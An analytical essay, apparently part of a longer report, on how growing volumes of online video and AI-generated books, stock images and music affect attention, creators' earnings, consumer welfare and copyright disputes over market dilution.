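In 2015 people uploaded about 400 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and the site held roughly 1.1 billion videos (Tubefilter, 2015). Zuckerman (2023) estimates in *How big is YouTube?* that people posted more than 4 billion videos in 2023, or about 11 million a day. YouTube's own figure from April 2025 is more than 20 million a day. Zuckerman counts only public videos, so the two daily figures may not cover the same kinds of videos.

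YouTube had about 10 billion public videos at the end of 2022 and 13.3 billion a year later. *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) estimates the total at almost 15 billion. *TubeCensus* (2026) lists 106 million channels with an average of 46.3 videos each in October 2025, or about 4.9 billion videos. It estimates that these are 30–36% of all YouTube videos, but that percentage relies on the earlier estimates of the total, so it doesn't confirm them.

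More than half of the Hindi videos in the four-language study dated from 2023, and most were very short. McGrady and his co-authors think some of the growth may have come from short-video makers moving to YouTube after India banned TikTok in 2020.

At 400 hours a minute, a year of uploads came to less than two minutes for each of the 7.4 billion people alive in 2015, so people collectively had enough time to watch every video once. Most videos go unwatched because people choose the same popular ones or never come across the rest.

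### Guessing video addresses

Researchers who find videos through searches or recommendations mostly find popular ones. *Web Video in Numbers* (2017) used a crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, and found a median of 3,161 views per video. According to the paper, its collection probably has little or no bias towards popular videos, because it includes many with few views and some with none.

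In *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used a program to find videos by trying random addresses, much as pollsters dial random telephone numbers. This method is equally likely to find popular and unpopular videos. Each video's address ends in an 11-character code. The first ten characters can each take 64 values and the last can take 16, which gives 2^64, or 18.4 quintillion, possible codes.

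Almost every guess fails, so the team needed shortcuts. YouTube's search engine ignores capitalization, so one query can cover many codes. With this and other shortcuts, each query tested about 32,000 codes.

After months of guessing video codes, the team had found 10,016 videos, with an average of 1.87 billion failed guesses for each, according to RedShark News' *YouTube statistics highlight one of the problems with the creator economy*. At that rate, YouTube's 18.4 quintillion possible codes would lead to about 9.9 billion videos.

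Zheng, Keeney and colleagues now sample YouTube videos with a faster method, which searches for the part of a video's code before a hyphen. Their paper, *TubeStats and TokStats* (2026), reports that YouTube has become more likely to block automated queries, partly because AI companies collect its videos as training data. This has made new samples harder to draw.

### Where the views go

The median video in the random sample had 39 views, according to Zuckerman, though other summaries of the study give 35 and 41. The crawler's median was about 80 times as high. Only 13% of the videos in the random sample had more than 1,000 views and 4.9% had none, according to the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023). The 16 most popular of the roughly 10,000 videos had more than half of all the views.

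Correcting the muddled labels in IntoTheMinds' *Research reveals YouTube's most secret stats* gives a mean of 5,868 views, far above the median. The mean is much less reliable than the median, because the sample took about one video in a million and so probably missed all the biggest hits. The true mean could well be higher.

McGrady wrote in an article excerpted in beSpacific's *What We Discovered on 'Deep YouTube'* that videos with at least 10,000 views made up less than 4% of uploads but received nearly 94% of the traffic. Tubefilter's 2015 figures from the analytics company Tubular Labs allow a rough comparison.

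| | 2015 | Late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos on YouTube | 1.1 billion | About 10 billion |
| Share with at least 10,000 views | 5% | Just under 4% |
| Those videos' share of all views | 95% | 94% |
| Number with at least 10,000 views | 59 million | Almost 400 million |
| Average views of those videos | 126,000 | About 140,000 |
| Average views of all other videos | 380 | About 370 |

The number of videos rose about ninefold, yet the average audience of a popular video did not shrink. Total views grew almost as fast as uploads. Total attention to media may have grown less, because viewers may have come from television or other websites, and they may have spent less time on each view as short clips spread. Tubular Labs may also have missed many unpopular videos in 2015, as crawlers do.

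The number of uploads is therefore a poor measure of crowding. In late 2022, a new video competed mainly with the 400 million videos that had about 94% of all views. The other 9.6 billion had the remaining 6%. They could still make good videos harder to find, but Zuckerman notes that YouTube tends to recommend videos that already have at least 10,000 views, so most viewers rarely see the rest.

Many of these videos were also never meant as entertainment, such as homework, class lectures and recordings of Zoom meetings for people who had missed them. Someone who uploads a school concert may want no more than 39 views. Each such upload lowers the average value per title without taking viewers away from anyone else.

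### YouTube on the television set

Nielsen publishes a monthly breakdown of the time Americans spend with their television sets on. *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figures for August 2026. The table's earlier figures come from MediaPost's *August Nielsens* and, for YouTube, TheWrap's *YouTube, Disney, Netflix Hold Steady as Top 3 Most-Watched for August*.

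| Share of US television time | August 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 22% | 19.1% | 17.5% |
| Cable | 26.3% | 22.5% | 18.9% |
| All streaming, including YouTube | 41% | 46.4% | 49.6% |
| YouTube alone | – | 13.1% | 15.8% |
| Other uses of the set | 10.7% | 12.0% | 14.0% |

Broadcast and cable together fell from 48% of television time in August 2024 to 36% two years later. The starting share was unusually high because the Paris Olympics and the Democratic convention aired that month. In the second year, broadcast and cable lost 5.2 points, while YouTube gained 2.7 and the rest of streaming gained 0.5. YouTube's gain would explain only about half of that loss, even if all of it came from broadcast and cable.

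A share can also rise because other viewing falls. Between July and August 2026, YouTube's viewing time grew by 6%, but its share of total television time grew by 11%, from the 14.2% reported in Nielsen's *TV Usage Kicks Usual Summer Slowdown, Fueled by World Cup and Streaming* (2026). Total television time fell by 4.4% because the football World Cup had ended and children were going back to school. Broadcast viewing dropped by 14%, mostly because people had less reason to watch it.

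The exact figures are in dispute. MediaPost's column *Why Nielsen Keeps Publishing 'The Gouge'* (2026) accuses Nielsen of knowingly publishing wrong figures that favour streaming. Nielsen plans to change its method from the September report, to bring these figures closer to the ratings advertisers use to buy time. The revised figures will probably still show the long decline of broadcast and cable, but YouTube's 15.8% may change.

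YouTube accounted for about 8% of viewing on television sets at home in Britain in 2025, compared with 13% in the United States in August of that year. According to Ofcom, people in Britain watched YouTube on a television set for 19 minutes a day in 2025, up from nine in 2022.

British viewers watched 41 minutes of YouTube a day at home in 2025, across all devices. Ofcom describes this as a rise of 18% in a year, but Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2025) gives the regulator's 2024 figure as 39 minutes, which would make the rise only 5%. The smaller rise fits better with YouTube's share of home viewing, which grew by one percentage point to 15%.

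### Did online video add hours or move them?

Between 2022 and 2025, the time British people spent watching broadcasters' programmes at home, live or on demand, fell by 22 minutes a day, from 161 to 139. Time on video-sharing platforms such as YouTube and TikTok rose by eight minutes, from 43 to 51. The growth of these platforms can therefore account for at most a little over a third of the decline.

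Platforms such as YouTube account for even less of the latest fall in broadcast viewing, since time spent on them did not grow in 2025 while broadcasters lost 11 minutes. YouTube gained about three minutes on television sets that year, but viewing of such platforms on phones, tablets and computers fell by about as much. When a viewer switches from watching a YouTube cooking channel on a phone to watching it on a television, YouTube's share of television-set time rises, but the BBC loses no viewing time.

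In Britain, people aged 16 to 24 spend the most time on video-sharing platforms at home, at 82 minutes a day. Between 2022 and 2025, that time fell by six minutes a day, and their viewing of broadcasters' programmes fell by 11. Online video at home therefore cannot have drawn them away from broadcasters on balance over these years, though it may well have done so earlier.

People aged 75 and over watched 14 minutes more of broadcasters' programmes in 2025 than in 2022, and their total viewing also grew. Other video mostly added to their television viewing. In the United States, YouTube also benefited from older viewers, as viewing among people aged 50 and over rose by 9% in August 2026.

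These averages do not track individual viewers, so they cannot show what a person would have done without YouTube. The browsing records from American home computers come closer to showing this, and in them video and social media mostly took time from chat and news sites. The evidence suggests that online video has mainly replaced other screen time, with some additional viewing by older people and on phones.

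Online video and television also overlap. Broadcasters put programmes and clips on YouTube, and Ofcom counts this as YouTube viewing. People who stop watching a channel can therefore still watch its programmes, though the broadcaster then has to share the advertising revenue with YouTube.

### Advertising and creators' earnings

More video creates more advertising slots, which should lower the price of each slot unless advertisers also spend more. According to Nielsen's *Major Live Sports Events Bolster Broadcast* (2026), advertising-supported viewing made up 71.5% of American television time in the second quarter of 2026. Streaming accounted for more than 48% of that viewing, or about a third of all television time.

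British broadcasters' revenue is an indirect measure of prices. Commercial broadcasters' revenue fell by only 3% in 2025, mainly because of a fall in traditional television advertising, while viewing of broadcasters' programmes fell by 8%. Their revenue per hour of viewing therefore rose by about 5% before inflation. Revenue from their on-demand services grew by 9%, as did viewing of those services. These comparisons are again rough because the viewing figures include the BBC, but they suggest that broadcasters lost money because they lost viewers, and that each remaining hour of viewing kept its value to advertisers.

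YouTube pays creators 55% of the advertising revenue from ordinary videos, but only once a channel has at least 1,000 subscribers and a minimum amount of viewing. After that, income depends heavily on views.

Suppose a creator receives $3 per thousand views. A video with the median 39 views would earn 12 cents, if its channel qualified for payment. One with 10,000 views would earn $30, and one with 140,000, the average for the popular group, would earn $420. Even $420 would be too little to live on for long if the video took a week to make. Zheng and colleagues suggest that economists could use the distribution of views to estimate how many creators could plausibly earn an income, and they expect "not very many".

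Attention is concentrated even among successful channels. The Pew Research Center studied new videos posted in the first week of 2019 by channels with at least 250,000 subscribers. The top 10% of these videos received 79% of the views. A tenth of the channels posted 70% of the videos, which is broadly consistent with Strickler's account of content inflation.

Most uploaders do less badly than the concentration of views suggests, because many never wanted an income. The concentration matters more to people who spend hundreds of unpaid hours on a channel in the hope of making a living. In Mankiw and Whinston's model, excess entry wastes little when entry takes few resources, but these hours are among the resources used, and free hosting does not reduce them.

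### Budgets for professional video

Professional production grew during YouTube's first 17 years. The American channel FX, which kept the best-known count of scripted series, found 210 in 2009 and 599 in 2022, as streaming companies commissioned expensive dramas to win subscribers. The count fell to 516 in 2023, when strikes by writers and actors halted production and streaming companies cut costs.

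Amateur video may have made it harder for new series to find viewers, but it can hardly have been the main cause of a 14% drop in one year. The earlier rise is more informative, because companies nearly tripled the number of scripted series despite billions of free videos, probably because the two are poor substitutes for each other in an evening's viewing. Studios' willingness to spend depended on competition for subscribers, so it could end while the number of amateur videos kept rising.

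Spending in Britain has also held up so far. Excluding sport, public service broadcasters spent 2% more on new British programmes in 2025 than in 2024, though the increase may not have kept up with inflation. Their output of new British programmes rose by about 3% to just over 31,400 hours, after two years of decline.

British consumers also kept paying for video. Their spending on digital video, including subscriptions, rose from £4.62 billion in 2023 to £5.29 billion in 2025, while spending on pay television was almost unchanged at £6.22 billion. Much of the recent increase came from price rises, which viewers accepted even though YouTube was free.

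### What online video is worth to viewers

Viewers do not pay for most online video, so economists cannot infer its value from sales. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers instead asked Americans whether they would give up all online video services, such as YouTube and Netflix, for a year in return for a sum of money that varied from person to person. From the share who accepted each sum, they estimated that the median person would have wanted $1,173 to give them up in 2017, or about $3.20 a day.

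The choices about online video were hypothetical, and people may choose differently if they would really lose access. People also tend to demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. The estimate covers Netflix as well as YouTube, so it does not isolate the value of free video made by amateurs.

It also measures the value of having online video at all, which is very different from the value of having more of it. Someone might demand $1,173 to give up all online video but not notice if half the videos disappeared. The popular videos would meet most of that person's needs, and a missing video would often have a close substitute.

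Videos with fewer than 10,000 views get about 6% of all views, which suggests that their combined value might be small. If every view of online video were worth the same and people had nothing else to watch, losing those videos would cost the median person about $70 a year. If people could watch or do other things instead, the loss would be much smaller.

That calculation counts a grandparent's view of a school concert as worth no more than a stranger's view of a music video. It also includes videos only after people have had a chance to watch them. Every hit started with no views, and a site that had accepted only the 4% of uploads that seemed most likely to succeed would have rejected some hits.

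## Market studies of books and images since 2022

Aguiar and Waldfogel valued the extra songs of the 2000s by removing them from a model of the market and estimating what listeners would lose. Reimers and Waldfogel have since applied similar reasoning to books written with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Their working paper has gone through several versions since January 2026, and the estimated gain to readers has become much smaller.

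### Sampling ten million e-books

Amazon has more than two thirds of the world's e-book market, and its search page shows roughly how many new titles appear in a category each month. Reimers and Waldfogel used these counts to estimate that about 10 million English-language e-books appeared in 30 categories from 2020 to 2025. For each category and month, they then picked ten random pages of search results, with 16 books on each. The sample in the January version of their paper has more than 333,000 books, weighted to represent all 10 million.

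In the NBER paper *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, Reimers and Waldfogel report that monthly book releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025. They call this a tripling because releases had been nearer 100,000 a month until mid-2022. Annual releases rose less, by a factor of 2.4, from 1.29 million books in 2022 to 3.08 million in 2025.

Growth varied widely between categories. In travel, the busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many releases as the busiest month of 2022, and in self-help it had five times as many. In literature and fiction it had only 1.3 times as many, and in education and teaching the number fell slightly.

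ISBN counts showed no surge up to 2024 but rose in 2025. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, cite a count of more than 3.5 million self-published titles in 2025, 38.7% more than in 2024.

Amazon does not publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel measured a book's use by the number of ratings it had received. They checked this measure against sales estimates for earlier e-books and found a correlation of nearly 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after about seven months, where 1 would be a perfect match. About half of the sampled books had no ratings.

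Older books have had more time to collect ratings, so Reimers and Waldfogel projected every book's total to six years after release. To do this, they counted each book's ratings twice, about two months apart in the May version, and calculated how fast ratings grow at each age. The projection matters most for books from late 2025, which had been on sale for only a few months. If AI books go out of date faster than others, the projection will overstate their popularity.

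### Percentiles and ranks

Suppose 1,000 books come out in a category each month, and 100 of them get at least 500 readers. Later, 3,000 come out each month, and 150 get that many. The share of books with at least 500 readers has halved, from 10% to 5%, so the book at the 90th percentile (more popular than 90% of releases) has fewer readers than before. But the 100th most popular book of the month probably has more.

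Reimers and Waldfogel found this pattern on Amazon. Average usage and usage at each percentile fell after 2022. In the May version, they estimate that usage of a typical book fell by about 35% in a category whose releases doubled, compared with a category whose releases did not grow. At most ranks, however, usage rose.

Reimers and Waldfogel reported in January that the top 100 releases per month in each category had not improved, while the next thousand had. In May, using newer ratings, they found no improvement in the top 200.

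Some of the improvement at lower ranks is arithmetic, because if existing books keep their readers, adding books can raise the readership of whichever book ranks 1,000th but cannot lower it. The more informative measures are how far up the list the improvement reaches and how many people read those books. By the January estimates, a book ranked 100th sells an average of 2,291 copies in five years, and one ranked 1,000th sells 397. The medians are 686 and 57, and all figures include some borrowing through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service.

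AI therefore helped fill the part of the list where a typical book sells between a few dozen and several hundred copies. The top tenth of releases received about 90% of all ratings. The random long tail depends on surprise hits. By this measure, the surge had not made the biggest hits bigger.

### Books with detected AI

For the May version, Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram Labs' AI-text detector. They classed a book as AI if the detector found any AI text in its preview. The detector flagged almost no books from before 2023, but it flagged more than 60% of new releases by late 2025. The share would have risen to a similar level if AI books accounted for all growth since 2022, which suggests that the detector works well and that AI explains most of the surge.

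AI books averaged six ratings, compared with about 82 for human-written books. Many of the human-written books had been on sale longer, but AI books still received 61% fewer ratings after adjusting for age, category and month of release. They also had lower average star ratings (4.2 compared with 4.5) and cost about half as much.

Most of this gap comes from differences between authors who use AI and those who don't. Reimers and Waldfogel followed individual authors in eight narrow categories, such as world history and romantasy. More than 40% of books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI-generated material, compared with about 10% for established authors. Among established authors, those who had been less successful used AI more.

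In 2025, AI books in these categories received 78% fewer ratings than other books. When the same author published both kinds, the AI books received only 29% fewer. Reimers and Waldfogel suggest that AI has improved since 2023, when the same-author gap was 35%, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure that the gap narrowed.

Some authors publish many books that hardly anyone reads. Until 2022, the tenth most prolific author in these categories released about 20 books a year. In 2025, the figure passed 100. One author had 456 titles in the sample, which had 37 ratings in total.

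### Why the estimated gain to readers shrank

In January, Reimers and Waldfogel used the nested logit formula to estimate that readers gained 21% more consumer surplus from the 6.7 million books released in 2023–25 than from the 3.6 million released in 2020–22. They had not yet tested books for AI.

They also calculated the surplus from other numbers of books, drawn at random from the 2023–25 releases. If the number had not grown, surplus would have been 13% lower than in 2020–22, because the average book was less popular. If it had doubled, surplus would have been 24% higher, and if it had tripled, as it did in the busiest months, 53% higher. The January abstract therefore reported a gain of "a quarter to a half".

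The May version compares each year's releases with the same releases minus the AI books. The table's figures for books without AI are calculated from the paper's totals and AI shares.

| Year | All releases | Share with AI | Releases without AI | Gain in surplus from AI books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | About 0% | 1.29 million | – |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million | 0.4% |
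| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million | 7.2% |

The January estimates treated every difference between the two periods as an effect of AI. They also included books that people wrote without AI in that effect. In the May figures, about 60% of the 2023–25 releases contained no detected AI, so tripling the number of books with the same mix would mean about 80% more human-written books than in 2020–22. But there were only about 23% more human-written books in 2025 than in an average year from 2020 to 2022. The excess human-written books assumed in the estimates probably accounted for much of the 53% gain, because human-written books are much more popular.

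The latest version is titled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026). Its abstract says that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly" but gives no percentage. The title now has "Usage" in place of "Quality". This fits the data better because ratings measure a book's usage more directly than its quality.

The May method could not have shown a loss, because the nested logit formula counts every extra book that anyone uses as a gain and leaves out the time and effort of searching, so only the size of the estimated gain is informative. To see how easily searching could matter, suppose a reader gets $100 of surplus from the human-written books released in 2025. AI books would add about $7. If the reader values time at $10 an hour, an extra 43 minutes of searching over the year would cancel that gain.

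The January scenario with no growth produced a loss only because worse books replaced better ones. It did not account for the effort of searching for books either.

The size of the gain also depends on σ, which measures how similar the books are. Reimers and Waldfogel set it at 0.443, based on their earlier research on books. The gain in 2025 falls to 3.2% with a σ of 0.75, about what Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated for digital songs, and rises to 9.8% with a σ of 0.25.

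All these percentages refer to the surplus from one year's new books. Readers can also choose older books, so the gain must be a smaller share of everything they get from reading.

The number of ratings can also overstate what a book is worth, because someone who buys a travel guide, finds it useless and gives it one star still adds to its measured usage. Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text but does not tell buyers.

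### Revenue of books without AI

Reimers and Waldfogel counted books and their ratings but did not measure what authors earned. Chakrabarty and colleagues studied revenue in a random sample of 14,419 novels, almost all self-published, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each novel through the same company's detector and sorted the novels by how much AI text it found. Their daily Amazon sales estimates came from one of the five largest publishers.

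| AI text in the book | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These figures cover sales up to 90 days after release. Books with more than 25% AI text ("AI novels") made up a smaller share of sales than of titles, but their share of quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. AI novels can also be surprise hits. The bestselling one sold 80,431 copies in a year and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's commission.

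Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasise that the number of novels with sales in a given quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. This is weak evidence of crowding because their sample contains only novels published since January 2023, so it starts with almost nothing on sale. Even with no AI and a steady number of new novels each quarter, the number of titles on sale would grow faster than revenue, because most books sell best soon after release.

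Their comparison of revenue in the first 90 days is much better because it gives old and new books the same time to sell. Average revenue per novel with any sales fell in six of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases, and in seven of eight for novels with no AI text. The second result matters more because poorly selling AI novels could have lowered the first average but not the second.

The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI was adopted latest and least. Revenue per novel written without AI rose by 35% in those genres, which suggests that the declines elsewhere were not just part of a general slump in fiction.

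But eight genres are too few to establish a cause, and they differ in many other ways. AI novels were already spreading in 2024, yet revenue per book rose that year for all three groups before falling in 2025. The human-written novels of 2025 may also have come from less experienced authors than those of 2023. Researchers would need to follow the same authors over time to rule this out.

Another weakness of the revenue figures is that the sales data do not separate purchases from reading through Kindle Unlimited, which pays authors from a shared pool. Chakrabarty and colleagues multiplied all units by the retail price, so if readers shifted towards the subscription service, authors' income could have changed differently from the revenue estimates.

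The results are also hard to reconcile with the ratings data, in which usage of human-written books stayed roughly constant. But Reimers and Waldfogel also included non-fiction and books from traditional publishers, so their average could miss a loss among self-published novelists. Their projection of later ratings could also hide a recent fall in usage.

### AI images on a stock photo platform

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied one of the largest stock image platforms, which supply pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. In December 2022, the platform announced that it would accept AI images if their makers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The platform continued to ban AI images that show real brands, for copyright reasons.

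Goldberg and Lam used the ban to form a comparison group. They treated each of 1,841 search terms as a small market, and compared ordinary terms such as "tennis ball" with brand names such as Starbucks. If output rose by 50% for ordinary terms and by 10% for brands over the same months, they would attribute roughly the difference to AI. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as a change in the platform's total number of customers.

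The table shows the estimated effects from the seventh month after the announcement onwards. "Artists" means those active in a given month, and the right-hand column counts only artists who published images made without AI.

| Monthly outcome | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | −20% |
| Artists | +89% | −22% |
| New images that sold | +48% | −32% |
| Share of new images that sold | −4.8 points | −5.6 points |

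The paper's introduction gives lower figures for new images (78%) and sales (39%) because it leaves the estimates in logarithms. The table shows them converted to percentages.

These estimates allow a rough calculation of business stealing. Suppose buyers would have used 100 new images for a search term if no AI images were available. With AI images available, they use 148, of which 80 are made with AI and 68 without. Of the 80 AI images, 32 replace other images and 48 are additional, so about 40% of AI images' sales come at the expense of images made without AI. The split is approximate because the estimates average percentage changes across search terms of very different sizes. Some of the additional sales may also have come from other platforms.

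Artists began to leave before they faced any competition from AI images. In the six months after the announcement, the number of new images made without AI fell by about 14%.

Goldberg and Lam measured quality by training a program on images sold before generative AI to predict which ones would sell. The average score of new images rose by less than half a point from 49.4. It rose slightly even for images made without AI, which suggests that the artists who left were the weaker ones. The score measures how closely new images resemble what buyers wanted before AI.

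The paper measured variety by converting each image into a list of numbers that describe its content, then calculating how widely each month's new images were spread. Its introduction puts the increase in variety at 28–35%, depending on the measure, but the estimate in its main results implies only about 6%. AI images tended to differ from what a market already offered, while the remaining images made without AI became slightly less varied.

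Search terms with few images changed the most, and some switched almost completely to AI. Images of people were a partial exception, because the platform requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears. Many AI images still entered that market, but fewer traditional artists left it.

Goldberg and Lam's model includes the effort of searching, which the calculation for books leaves out. In the model, if AI images are poor enough and numerous enough, buyers give up and the market shrinks. But sales on this platform grew, so the additional images attracted more use than the clutter discouraged.

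This is good evidence against a collapse, but it has two weaknesses. Goldberg and Lam could see only whether an image had ever sold, not how often. The comparison group is also not completely separate. A buyer who switches from a branded image to an AI one raises sales in one group and lowers them in the other, which exaggerates the effect.

### Displacement of images and books

The number of images made without AI fell by a fifth, while the number of human-written books held up. Reimers and Waldfogel suggested in January that part of this contrast arises because the two studies counted different things. Goldberg and Lam counted images made without AI and the artists who make them, so a photographer who switches to AI drops out of both counts while still working. Reimers and Waldfogel counted all releases by authors who were active before 2023, whether or not they used AI, and found that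 these authors' output rose from 2024 onward.

That can't be the whole explanation. In the May data, the number of books without AI was higher in 2025 than in 2022. According to the latest abstract, established authors kept their output of books without AI stable, so the extra books they released must have contained some AI content.

Buyers of images and books also pay in different ways. Customers of the image platform pay a monthly fee for a fixed number of images, and each AI image they choose uses up part of that allowance. The platform charges the same for every image, so a traditional artist cannot compete on price. By contrast, a reader who buys a $5 AI novel can still buy another novel the same day.

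The contrast is partial because about half of the sampled e-books were also available through Kindle Unlimited, which costs $12 a month and has no such limit. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that novels without AI text had a smaller lead over AI novels in genres with more titles in the service. The difference was about 8.5 percentage points in share of sales. Subscription may make it easier for AI works to replace others, but with so few genres the pattern could be a coincidence.

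The works differ too. A journalist who needs a picture of a petrol pump probably doesn't care who took it, while many readers look for a particular author. AI images also scored as well as traditional ones on Goldberg and Lam's measure of quality, but AI books were much less popular than human-written ones.

Finally, the count of human-written books lacks a comparison group, which the image study has. If the number of such books would have grown by 25% without AI, an actual rise of 13% between 2022 and 2025 would conceal considerable displacement. Reimers and Waldfogel note that two other studies, one of them on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, also found that AI reduced the output of human-made images, which makes books the exception so far.

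### Market dilution in copyright law

American law lets people copy protected works without permission if the use is fair. Courts weigh four factors, the fourth being the effect on the original work's market or value. The usual concern is that people will buy the copy instead of the original. Market dilution is a broader theory that also counts harm from works that don't reproduce the original, as when a company copies books to train a model and the model's output crowds those books out of the market.

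This is the saturation argument applied to producers' income. The authors could have a case even if readers gain from the new books, because the fourth factor concerns the market for the authors' work.

The US Copyright Office endorsed the theory in a 2025 report on AI training, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. The Global Legal Post's *Anthropic, Meta fair use rulings in AI training expose judicial split* reports the Office's view that courts should consider how widespread AI use might weaken the incentive to create, even if the full harm has not yet appeared.

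A federal court in California considered dilution in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in which authors sued Meta for training its language models on their books without permission. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025, but wrote that such training would be illegal "in many circumstances" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta*, 2025).

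Meta won because of the arguments the authors chose. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Growing Momentum for AI's Fair Use Defense*, the judge faulted them for "two flawed theories of market harm" and for not presenting meaningful evidence of how the training affected the market for their books. Winters and Mechling (2025) note that any meaningful evidence of dilution would have been enough for the authors' case to proceed past that stage.

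Chakrabarty and colleagues quote the questions that Chhabria wanted evidence to answer: whether AI-generated and human-written books compete in the same markets, how much the competition reduces sales, and whether the effect will grow as AI books become better and more numerous.

Days earlier, William Alsup, another judge in the same district, had ruled on similar training by Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. *Training on Trial* (2026), an article in the Journal of the Copyright Society, describes how the two judges differed over market harm, with only Chhabria taking dilution seriously. Alsup did find that Anthropic's use of pirated copies infringed copyright, which led to a very large settlement.

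Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, reports that on 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld a fair use ruling for Thomson Reuters against the AI company Ross Intelligence. Madigan writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, and believes the reasoning threatens generative AI too. But Ross had built a legal search tool that competed directly with Thomson Reuters' own, so the harm came from one rival product and did not depend on a flood of new works.

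Dilution is now in dispute in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI. Techdirt reported in September 2026 that the US Justice Department had filed a brief supporting fair use. The Authors Alliance and 55 other outside parties have filed briefs in the case. The Alliance also opposes the dilution theory, for reasons Kang (2026) explains in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. It argues that a legal rule "does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it", so a court that accepted dilution for AI could later apply it to other uses that help people produce many competing works. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) similarly objects that competition is not infringement.

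Chakrabarty, the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg and their colleagues address Chhabria's three questions directly. AI and human-written novels compete in the same Amazon genres, and the AI novels' share of sales has grown. The evidence on the second question, how much human authors lose, is suggestive but does not establish causation. It also concerns self-published fiction, so a historian with a large publisher would need evidence from a different market. Goldberg and Lam have stronger causal evidence, but it concerns stock images.

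Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked for phrases in the novels that occur in five or fewer books on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. One such phrase from the AI novels was "The question circled his mind like a vulture". These phrases covered 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI novels, 37.7% in the top 50 without AI text, and 19.1% in award-winning novels without AI text. The method cannot show that a model copied a particular book, and the high figure for human bestsellers suggests that much of the overlap comes from the conventions of popular fiction.

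Neither study separates the harm caused by copying from the harm caused by AI in general. If models trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could write romances that sold equally well, human novelists would face the same competition, and none of their lost income would be due to the copying of their books.

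## Platform data on AI music, video and posts

Reimers and Waldfogel had to estimate a book's readership from its ratings. Music streaming services can count every play, and some also check whether new tracks are AI-generated. Those services can compare AI's share of new tracks with its share of plays.

### AI's share of new music

The French streaming service Deezer (2026) reports that it received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025, roughly 10% of new tracks. By April 2026 the number was almost 75,000 a day, or 44%. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reported in July that AI tracks had passed half of daily uploads for the first time. In October, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reported nearly 90,000 a day, with the AI share still above half only on peak days.

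Deezer's figures imply that uploads of other tracks rose slightly, from about 90,000 a day in January 2025, when 10,000 AI tracks were 10% of uploads, to about 95,000 in April 2026. AI tracks therefore came on top of other music, whereas on the stock image platform the number of images made without AI fell by a fifth. But Deezer's other tracks include songs made partly with AI, so the number made without any AI may have fallen.

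Deezer's detector looks for generally inaudible traces that music generators leave in the audio. The company says it misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. At those rates, it misses about 180 AI tracks a day and wrongly flags fewer than ten human ones.

Deezer counted 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. Even 90,000 uploads a day throughout the first eight months of 2026 would bring the total to only about 35 million. The detector may also have found AI tracks uploaded earlier, in which case the cumulative total is a poor measure of the pace of new uploads.

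Fully AI-generated music also makes up more than a third of monthly uploads to Apple Music, according to *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026). *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (Euronews, 2026) reports that almost 40% of the music released worldwide in July 2026 used AI. That figure isn't directly comparable with those for fully generated tracks, because "used AI" could cover much more.

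### AI's share of listening

AI tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and most are never played. Deezer judged up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, meaning that uploaders had software or hired accounts play the tracks repeatedly to collect royalties. If 85% is right, genuine listening to AI tracks was between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. Another passage in Deezer's April release gives the fraudulent share as up to 70%, which would double the range to 0.3–0.9%.

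Deezer keeps detected AI tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and its editors' playlists, though listeners can still find them through a search or a link. The low share therefore does not measure how much AI music people would choose if Deezer recommended it like other music.

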